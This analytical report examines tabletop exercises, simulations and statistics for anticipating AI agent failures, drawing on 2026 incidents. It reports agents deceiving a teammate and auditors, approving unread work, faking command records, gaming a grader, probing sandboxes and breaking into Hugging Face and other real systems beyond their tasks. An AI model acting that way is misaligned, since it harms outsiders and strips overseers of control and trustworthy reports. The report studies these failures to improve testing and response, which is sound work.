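The exercise closest to an ordinary organization's problems comes from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which analysts are using a tool that detects deepfakes (realistic videos or recordings made with AI) to judge whether a video with grave international consequences is real. Then a data scientist discovers that the tool is biased.

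Apart from its unusual stakes, the scenario is an ordinary one in which an employee finds a fault in a system that colleagues rely on, no attacker is involved, and somebody has to decide whether to keep using it. The wholesaler's staff would face the same choice if their stock agent turned out to underestimate orders from small clinics. But the deepfake detector only produces an assessment, so the players have time to argue before anyone acts on it, whereas the stock agent might already have placed the orders.

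Brennen's slides don't include results from the role-play, so they are evidence of what In-Q-Tel thinks people should practice. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone puts it into use, because it can take weeks to understand why a system failed. The plan describes what to do with the system while the cause is unknown. For the wholesaler's support agent, it might let the agent keep drafting address changes but require an employee to approve each one.

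Brennen also lists nine topics for an incident policy. Several are familiar, such as who decides and who communicates. Others are easier to forget, such as how to reproduce the failure, how to preserve affected data, and when to keep watching a system or step in. The choice between watching and stepping in would make a good inject, because a team that watches the agent for another ten minutes may learn what is wrong with it while the damage grows.

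### Incidents without an attacker

In 2021, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI examined 169 AI incidents and found that 95% involved no attacker. The causes included unauthorized decisions, discrimination, user error and changes in the data that a system receives. The incidents happened between 1988 and 2021, before today's agents existed. All had appeared in the media, and journalists may notice an unfair algorithm more readily than an attack that a company has kept quiet.

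The share is lower in the Agent Incident Registry, which covers more recent events. Of its 184 records with realized harm, 87 (47%) came from failures without an attacker. Its sources include security advisories, which probably add more attacks, and attackers also have more to gain from a system that can send money or run commands. Neither figure is a true rate, but even by the lower one, an organization that practices only for attacks is ignoring nearly half of the known cases of harm.

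Most of the published exercises share that bias toward attackers. Hackers, criminals or a hostile state cause the trouble in CISA's first scenario and in the French and European ones. The cause matters because people respond differently to an intruder than to a faulty agent. Security staff know that a break-in is their responsibility, and nobody objects when they cut off the intruder. When a useful agent makes mistakes, its users may prefer to correct them quietly and keep it running.

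| Exercise | Players and length | Cause of the crisis | What the players revealed | What the writers decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first, 2024 | More than 50 specialists; four hours | Hackers get past an agent that defends e-mail | Needs for information sharing, which went into the playbook | Hackers can get past the agent |
| ANSSI's, 2025 | 200 professionals; one afternoon | Attackers exploit an office assistant and corrupt a camera system | AI and security specialists struggle to warn each other | The corrupted system causes an evacuation |
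| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 players in four groups; two hours each | Agents attack on their own | The response depends on who is to blame, and most groups overlooked communications | The agents spread worldwide and stay silent |
| European exercises, 2026 | 15 to 20 officials in each of three countries; two turns | Criminals misuse a model | Officials spend time debating whether it is a crisis | An equally capable model appears with few safeguards |
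| In-Q-Tel's role-play | 60 minutes | A detection tool is biased | No published results | A data scientist notices the bias |

Nothing in the last column is a discovery about AI, although some of it may well be realistic. ANSSI based its scenario on a risk analysis by French experts and compared it with how organizations use AI. Prompt injection certainly works on real assistants, but the evidence for that comes from tests and incidents, and the discussion during an exercise adds nothing to it.

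### The missing reports from ordinary companies

None of these exercises had a company's staff respond to a failure of their own agent. Consultancies publish scenarios for such exercises, but accounts of how they went are hard to find. A company that learns it can't stop its agent has little reason to tell customers, and a detailed report could help an attacker. Insurers, industry associations or CISA could collect results from many companies and publish them without naming the companies, as CISA did with its red-team assessments.

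Even a few numbers would be useful. If 30 companies each recorded how long their staff took to find someone who could stop the agent, other companies could see whether 12 minutes was typical or slow. The 30 companies could also record whether that person had the necessary permission and whether the company could reach its supplier.

A company can start with ANSSI's free kit, which includes the scenario in English, the questions and a guide for players. To rehearse a failure without an attacker, it would have to change the cause. In the wholesaler's version, an administrator has accidentally given the office assistant access to the payroll folder. When a sales manager asks the assistant to summarize a meeting about staffing for a client, it includes 14 employees' salaries in the e-mail it sends.

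The players would first learn that a client had received salary information, without being told how. They might spend the next half hour looking for an intruder while the assistant kept answering requests and could still read the payroll folder. The facilitator would time how long they took to restrict the assistant's access and ask who would tell the 14 employees.

The wholesaler could also give the original story, with an attacker, to a second group of staff. Two groups are too few to prove anything. But if the group with the attacker restricted the assistant in five minutes and the other spent 25 debating whether a mistake justified interrupting everyone's work, managers could ask about the difference in the debrief. They could ask why the groups responded so differently when the leak was the same and the assistant was equally able to cause another.

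## Whether a test can show a failure nobody planned for

In the published exercises on AI incidents, the writers chose how the AI system would fail, so they couldn't discover a kind of failure they hadn't thought of. Supporters of simulations think running the agents avoids this problem, and it partly does. But a test can still miss a failure because it never creates the right conditions, because the failure is too rare to turn up, or because the failure happens and nobody recognizes it. Repeating the test helps only with rare failures.

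### The limits of a script

The tabletop exercise would have gone the same way whatever the wholesaler's real support agent might have done, whether that was stopping after six edits or e-mailing every customer to apologize. A facilitator who improvises the agent's responses is still guessing what the agent would do.

A scripted exercise can still reveal human behavior that the planner didn't expect, because the players choose their own responses. In Cyber Storm IX, players called their cloud providers far less often than the organizers expected. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, three of the four groups planned a huge joint response without mentioning that the agents had probably compromised the networks it would depend on. A company can find unplanned coordination failures like these in a scenario about something else.

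Some failures involve both people and agents. Suppose the wholesaler's sales staff respond to the wrong edits by e-mailing the support desk a list of correct addresses. The support agent reads that mailbox and might treat the list as new requests. A tabletop exercise could show that staff would send the list, and an engineer at the table might notice the risk. But someone would have to run the agent to find out what it does with the e-mail.

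### What a running simulation adds

In a simulation, testers write the circumstances and leave the agents' conduct open. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on collusion between agents, describes an example. Two agents work together over ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes a task and then checks the other's work. It may accept the work only after reading the other agent's complete work log, and must otherwise reject it. But the agents may send each other only 1,000 characters, and every log is longer, so neither agent receives a complete one.

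An agent that follows the rule rejects the work and then learns that the work was correct. The same thing happens next time. Nobody attacks the agents or tells them to cheat, but they can gradually start approving work they haven't read.

A planner might never think of an inject in which two agents quietly stop checking each other. Here the testers needed only a rule that conflicted with a message limit, and offices often create such conflicts by accident. The testers still have to check whether the agents followed the rule. If they scored only whether each verdict matched the quality of the work, the agents that broke the rule would score higher.

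### Fifteen scenarios with several agents

The broadest attempt to study such failures is *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They built 15 scenarios in which agents set prices, share computing power, pass work along a chain or reach a decision as a group. They say they held the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed while varying who could talk to whom, which agent had authority, the mix of agents and the incentives. In practice they also varied some prompts, because they gave an agent authority by adding a few words.

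In one scenario, five agents handle a medical case in turn. The second applies clinical guidelines and reaches the correct treatment plan. The researchers instructed the third, which plays a senior clinician, to be biased and propose a wrong plan. The fourth checks for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth issues the final plan. The final plan was wrong in none of 10 runs when the last two agents had no information about the clinician's status, but in all 10 when their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong.

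In the other scenario, two drones explore a grid whose squares are worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone sees the whole map and reports the values to the other, which cannot check them. Both should maximize the team's score first and their own second. In eight trials, the first drone made 128 reports, of which 72 (56%) were false, and every trial included false reports. The first drone often understated the value of a good square and overstated that of a mediocre one, so the second drone took the mediocre square and left the good one free.

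These results show that a small change to the set-up can matter a lot, and that an agent may mislead a colleague without being told to. They are weaker evidence of how often such things happen at work. The researchers chose set-ups likely to cause trouble and ran most conditions three to ten times, with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. In a pricing scenario, sellers kept prices high in three of five runs when prompted to have a patient, profit-seeking personality, and in none of five when prompted only to think long-term. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

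Some of the failures may not come from interaction between agents. GPT-4o on its own asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but as the first agent in a chain it never did. It received the request directly from the user, before any other agent had acted, so the likelier cause is the role the researchers gave it. The test exposed a failure that testing the bare model would have missed, but an engineer could have found it by testing that one agent in its role.

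Huang and colleagues also defined beforehand what would count as a failure in each scenario. That makes the results easier to trust, but it means they were looking for failures they had already imagined. A failure can still be emergent even if people predicted it.

### Conduct that surprised the testers

UK AISI came closer to finding something unplanned in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge (*Incident Report*, 2026). Its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the most the models could do, they gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

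In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented people to vouch for it, and edited its earlier posts when somebody objected. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The most serious attempts failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

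Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models had no such cases in 44 runs between them. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reports that this happened in 19 of the 122 tests, but 19 is the number of actions. The article's subheading also says the agents escaped from sandboxes, but UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

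Difficulty was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. The testers had not specifically told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because they had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction.

UK AISI acknowledges that it didn't anticipate how far the agents would go, and the test itself had no way to detect it. On the fourth day, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then searched the records of all 122 runs. Testers who want to find unplanned failures therefore need to monitor more than the score and have someone read the records of what the agents did.

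In his post *Incident Report*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. He is right about the general danger. UK AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. Participants in a tabletop exercise who asked what an agent with this access could do to outsiders might well have identified the danger in an afternoon, but they would have been less likely to predict that one agent would leave accounts for the next.

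### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose an agent fails on one task in 10,000, and testers run it 500 times. The chance that they see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Suppose an agent fails on one task in 10,000. In a small number of test runs, testers will probably not see the failure, and they will release the agent. If it then does 50,000 tasks a day, it will fail about five times a day. The testers would have needed about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

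Testers can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when no run has failed. The highest failure rate p that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Chance that these runs would have shown a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with 50,000 tasks |
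|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | About 13,000 |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.06% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 5 |

The top row applies to another of the 15 scenarios, in which one agent tried to pass a secret number to another without a monitoring agent noticing. The attempt failed in all 10 runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that strict monitoring and the lack of a prearranged code greatly reduce this risk. But a method that works one time in four could still fail 10 times in a row, and the agents used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by today's standards.

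*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to try to predict rare failures without running the test 30,000 times. The method estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each question in a small test, tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the test gets larger, and extends the trend. The researchers used 900 questions to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but a forecast of one failure a day could still mean ten.

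The method needs rare failures to be extreme versions of something that already shows up in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains mathematically what goes wrong when they aren't. Suppose a small share ε of tasks belongs to a separate type that behaves differently from the rest. If testers run m tasks and the deployed agent does N, a failure of this type stays hidden until deployment when

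mε is much less than 1, and Nε is about 1 or more.

If 1 in 10,000 tasks is of the rare type, the expected number of them is 0.05 in the 500-run test (mε) and 5 in a day of 50,000 tasks (Nε). The test will probably contain none, so any forecast based on it will describe only the ordinary tasks. For the wholesaler, the rare type might be a task in which two agents edit the same customer's record in the same second, and trends in the ordinary edits would not predict what happens then.

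### Pairs, triples and runs that are not independent

The number of combinations to test grows quickly when agents work together. Twelve agents form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Running each pair 500 times takes 33,000 runs, and doing the same for each group of three takes another 110,000. Even then, the 500 runs of any one combination would have only a 4.9% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

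Engineers can reduce the work by testing only the agents that exchange messages or share data. But agents may find connections the engineers didn't intend. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate together achieved things they could not have alone, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

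All these calculations also assume that runs are independent, meaning that one run's result gives no information about another's. That often isn't true. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents had learned to approve each other's work without reading it. An auditor asked them whether they had received the complete log, and none of their 60 answers was a false yes. If the answers were independent, the rate of lying could hardly exceed 5%. But they came from only 10 shared histories, each with two agents answering in three episodes. If agents with the same history nearly always answer alike, the 60 answers amount to only about 10 observations, and the rate could be as high as 26%. When every answer is the same, the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

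UK AISI's runs depended on one another more directly, because later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left online. The 8% rate might therefore have been lower if staff had removed them after each run, but how much lower can't be calculated from the 122 runs.

Failures in use also cluster. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during tests. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Similarly, five failures a day may be only an average. If the failure depends on a faulty software update, an agent could work properly for months and then make thousands of errors in an afternoon. Tests run before the update would not reveal the problem, however many there were.

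### Searching for failures

Testers can create the conditions that seem likely to cause a rare failure instead of waiting for it to happen. Adversarial search programs such as X-AgentRed and OpenART do this automatically. Suppose the wholesaler's agents corrupt a record half the time when both edit it at once. If testers make both agents edit the same record at once in every run, they have a 97% chance of seeing the failure within five runs.

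The cost is that the 50% rate doesn't tell the wholesaler how often the failure will happen at work. For that, it needs to know how common the conditions are:

failure rate at work = how often the conditions occur × how often they lead to failure

If two agents edit the same record at once in 2 of every 10,000 tasks an organization logs, and about half of those cases fail in testing, the overall failure rate from this cause is about 1 in 10,000. This estimate works for conditions that ordinary logs record. It doesn't work when an attacker creates the conditions, because attackers choose when to act. It also doesn't work when a search program has changed so many things that nobody can tell which ones contributed to the failure.

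A search is also limited by its goal. A program that searches for wrong addresses will become good at causing them, but it may miss an agent that discloses a care home's data along the way. People who read the records are more likely to notice the disclosure, so testers should have them read some successful runs as well as the failures.

### AI players in war games

Another way to see more unplanned events is to run exercises with AI models in place of people. A company can seldom gather its staff more than a few times a year, but AI players could play the same scenario hundreds of times in a day. Military researchers have tried this more than anyone else, and their results give reason to be careful when interpreting such games.

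*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three war games in which AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first game, the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

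Earlier research had led League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to expect escalation from the start. In simulations by the political scientist Kenneth Payne, players used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Other researchers blame the models' training text, which they think contains far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the objective given to the players. But their games also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move instead of choosing from a menu, and they ran each version only a few times. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

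The proposed experiment would use one model and one scenario, varying only the type of move and whether the players set their own goals. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, the researchers could reliably detect a rise in nuclear use from 50% to 70%. A few hundred runs would therefore be enough to settle a question that matters beyond war games, since anyone who tests agents has to know whether a failure comes from the model or from the instructions in the test.

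Repeating a game many times doesn't remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. In another set of games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, probably because the model was repeating history. The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers gave nine models the same crisis in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

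AI players are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with older AI models in the same war game and found that the two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a research institute at George Mason University, reports that the model that played Russia in a NATO exercise could be too rational and tended to underrepresent leaders' psychology and political instability.

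The same weakness would affect a company's exercise. An AI model playing the wholesaler's warehouse clerk would probably report the glove order promptly and keep asking until somebody stopped the order, because it wouldn't want to go home on a Friday evening or worry about annoying the purchasing manager. If an AI player gets stuck, the planner has found a scenario worth giving to the staff, but a smooth run isn't evidence that people would manage as well.

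An AI player is far more useful when it represents an AI agent, if it has the same model, instructions and tools as the agent at work. The wholesaler could have its real stock and pricing agents take part in an exercise while staff play themselves. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, describes a similar game in which six people played alongside AI agents with assigned temperaments. It recommends such games as a quick way to test how people and AI work together. Neither the staff nor the agents follow a script in this arrangement, so both could surprise a planner.

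### Predictions registered before deployment

Researchers could test how well each method anticipates real failures by having teams record their predictions. Before a company puts an agent into use, one team would run a tabletop exercise and another a simulation. Each team would then list up to 20 types of failure it expects within a year, with a probability for each, and deposit the list with an outsider such as an insurer.

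The predictions would have to be specific. "The agent does something unexpected" would match almost anything. "The support agent changes an address because of an instruction in an e-mail" is specific enough because it identifies the agent, the trigger and the harm. A third list, copied from the most common failures in the Agent Incident Registry, would show whether either method predicts failures better than spending an hour reading the registry.

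A year later, people who don't know where each list came from would compare all three with the company's records of incidents and near-misses. Suppose 40 companies recorded a total of 200 types of failure. If the simulations had predicted 90 of these and the exercises 60, with 40 on both lists, the two methods together would have predicted 110 and missed the other 90, or 45%. A high share of missed failures would strengthen the case for containment, and a low share would be a good reason to spend more on whichever method had predicted the most.

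The comparison has to allow for companies that act on their predictions. If the wholesaler expects its agent to obey malicious e-mails and blocks them, the failure never happens and the prediction looks wrong. Companies should therefore also record each time a safeguard stops an action and count it as a correct prediction.

Incident records also leave out failures that nobody noticed. To find some of them, an independent reviewer could read a random sample of each agent's tasks. By the rule of three, a reviewer who read 1,000 tasks would probably find a type of failure only if it affected at least 3 tasks in 1,000. The researchers would still depend on customers and staff to report rarer failures.

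## Whether agents behave in deployment as they do in tests

Suppose the wholesaler runs its support agent through 1,000 simulated mornings and finds wrong edits in two of them. The company still has to decide whether to expect the same on 1,000 real mornings, because the simulated office may be simpler than the real one, or the agent may recognize the test and behave differently. The sandbox may also have an opening to real systems that nobody knows about, so the agent could do real harm while its testers think everything is simulated.

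AI companies ran into all of these problems in 2026, and their reports on them are some of the best evidence of how well test results predict agents' behavior in real work.

### What a sandbox leaves out

Many tests end too early to catch failures that emerge during long runs. Anthropic reported that each test run in which Claude models attacked real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join an unauthorized message board.

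Test builders also tend to write tasks that can be solved, while at work a missing file or an expired password can make a task impossible. During training in May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any other agent to upload the missing file. Other agents found similar notes and began leaving their own.

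Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested agents on a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It is now adding impossible tasks, tasks with thousands of steps and tasks for several agents to its tests.

A test can also have fewer safeguards than the workplace. Both companies had left out some of their usual ones to measure the most their models could do. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. (The harness was ChatGPT's according to one passage of OpenAI's report and Codex's according to another.) Both rates came from tests, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent behaves with customers.

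### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in deployment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this possibility without believing it or changing what it does. Still, the testers had very few cases in which the model showed no suspicion.

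Anthropic also noticed that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and it says this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in one test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at noticing that a weakened sandbox is probably a test. The two percentages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

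A simple formula shows why this matters. If s is the share of tasks in which the agent suspects a test, then

harm rate = s × (harm rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (harm rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured harm rate will be about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, the harm rate in deployment will be about 18%, ten times as high. These harm rates are invented, and the true gap between them could be zero.

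Testers could analyze the runs without suspicion separately, but if 96% of 500 runs involved suspicion, only 20 would remain. Even if none of those 20 showed harm, the true rate of harm in such runs could plausibly be as high as 14%. The 20 would also differ from the rest, since the most realistic scenarios presumably arouse the least suspicion.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. A language model writes the messages from the simulated people in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic concedes that they can read that way. An ordinary company has an advantage because it can fill its sandbox with its own old e-mails, including the typing errors and unfinished conversations. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterward. Evaluation awareness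 weakens the audits most directly, which makes monitoring and investigation more important.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent is given a known software flaw and must build a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. There are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some are probably impossible.

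Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They could all download software from the same internal service, and they discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in these messages.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, and could have submitted these answers for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't using.

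Some agents coordinated others and gave them assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others learned to run one command while making their records show another. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained small trials of this trick.

This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents thought the company's systems might hold clues about the grader. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials that people had exposed online, and the next day agents broke into the company's production systems. About 700 took part, even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

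The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although other copies of that model had joined the attack. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scope was too narrow and that an investigation under these terms wasn't truly independent. The criticism matters most for explaining why the agents behaved this way, since METR had no mandate to trace the behavior back to their training. The basic sequence of events is better supported, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have also published accounts of it.

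### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents the company had found by the end of July. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

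In all four incidents, a model had to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a secret. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew until July that the connection was open.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it interpreted the target | How the run ended |
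|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and downloaded its users' data | As a real company that had agreed to take part | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
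| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As a simulation | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | As a copy of the internet, and later as real | It stopped on its own |

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. In most of Anthropic's reruns from the same point, the model continued the attack.

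Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the testing software kept the run going. It tried to quit seven more times and attacked the outsider between those attempts.

### When a model mistakes the real world for a test

Mythos 5 behaved badly because it believed it was in a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that it makes a model behave well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it had reached was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

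Anthropic tested how seriously to take this belief. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement from the model that the evidence was real. The researchers then reran a key moment with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of these reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. When the reruns included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

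A model's statements about its surroundings are a poor guide to what it will do. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

An agent working in an office could also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models lean toward assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. In one training task, Mythos 5 correctly judged that it was in a sandbox and used that to justify paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. If the wholesaler had a customer called Test Valley Clinic, named after a river in England, an agent might take the name for a leftover from testing and delete a real clinic's account.

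Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. This time the model was right, so the results can't show what the newer models would do to a real company. The program running the test was also set up to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates.

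Anthropic tested eight released models in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them carried it out. A model that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The simplified version included notes from other agents but did not have hundreds of agents working together, so it is weak evidence about what the same models would do in a group that large.

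These incidents revealed conduct that the companies' earlier tests had missed, which supports the case for running agents. But the agents harmed outsiders in the process. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organizations, and the two it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the attack.

### What a tabletop exercise could have caught

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the service, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how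 significant the agents' messages were.

A facilitator could have shown the same people the same alert and asked them who may stop a test, and on what evidence. OpenAI has since decided that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A two-hour discussion could well have produced that rule. OpenAI is also clarifying who decides on pauses, containment and calls to affected companies.

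Anthropic and Irregular could have asked each other who had checked that the test machines couldn't reach the internet. If each company had named the other, they would have found the problem before any model did. Someone would still have had to try the connection, because both companies could have agreed that the machines were isolated and been wrong. Asking this wouldn't have protected OpenAI, whose agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software service.

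An exercise would also have shown how hard it is to reach a victim. Organizers can easily ask participants in advance whom they would call at a company their agent had broken into. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wondering whether its own data was safe, and didn't find evidence of its agents' involvement until July 20. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday, notified the organizations the following Monday, and three days later was still trying to reach one of them.

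No one would have predicted from discussion that agents would risk their own scores to help others, or that strong evidence of a real target would barely change what Mythos 5 did. People would also have overestimated how well their instructions would work. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. An engineer could have found the fault that trapped Opus 4.6 by trying the quit command once.

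### SANS's nine questions

The security training organization SANS has drawn up nine questions from a July 2026 incident at an unnamed company whose description fits Hugging Face. The company's monitoring raised alerts, but their severity was too low to page anyone on call over the weekend. The questions are about defending against someone else's agent, but most apply equally to a company's own.

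| Subject | What SANS asks | How a company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would a slow attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday get someone out of bed within the hour? | Trigger a harmless alert at that time |
| Investigation | How long would it take to turn a flood of evidence into one reliable timeline? | Time an engineer with old logs |
| Identity | What has a randomly chosen software account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Pick an account and look |
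| Credentials | How long would it take to replace every credential? | Replace them |
| Model access | If an AI provider refused to analyze material from the attack, could you switch to another model? | Discuss it, then try the backup |
| Agent privilege | What limits your agents, and does the limit hold? | Have a red team attack it |
| Integrity | Could you prove that nobody tampered with your files, or only that you found no sign of it? | Alter a test file and see whether anyone can tell |
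| Vendor incident | If a supplier's test breaks into your systems, whom do you call, and what do you owe customers? | Discuss it |
| Exercises | Have you rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week? | Check the records |

SANS uses the questions to promote its courses, but a company can answer them without buying one. Most require someone to take action, but the vendor question works well as a discussion. Hugging Face had to deal with it without warning, and few response plans are likely to cover a supplier that breaks in by accident.

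### Human error or misbehaving agents

Some people think it is misleading to blame the agents. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, argues that only humans go rogue. He says a company that doesn't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when the software tries everything, and that talk of rogue agents suggests the companies could have done little to stop them. McKerchar, who works for the security vendor Sophos, similarly reads the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a failure of containment in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Anthropic first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

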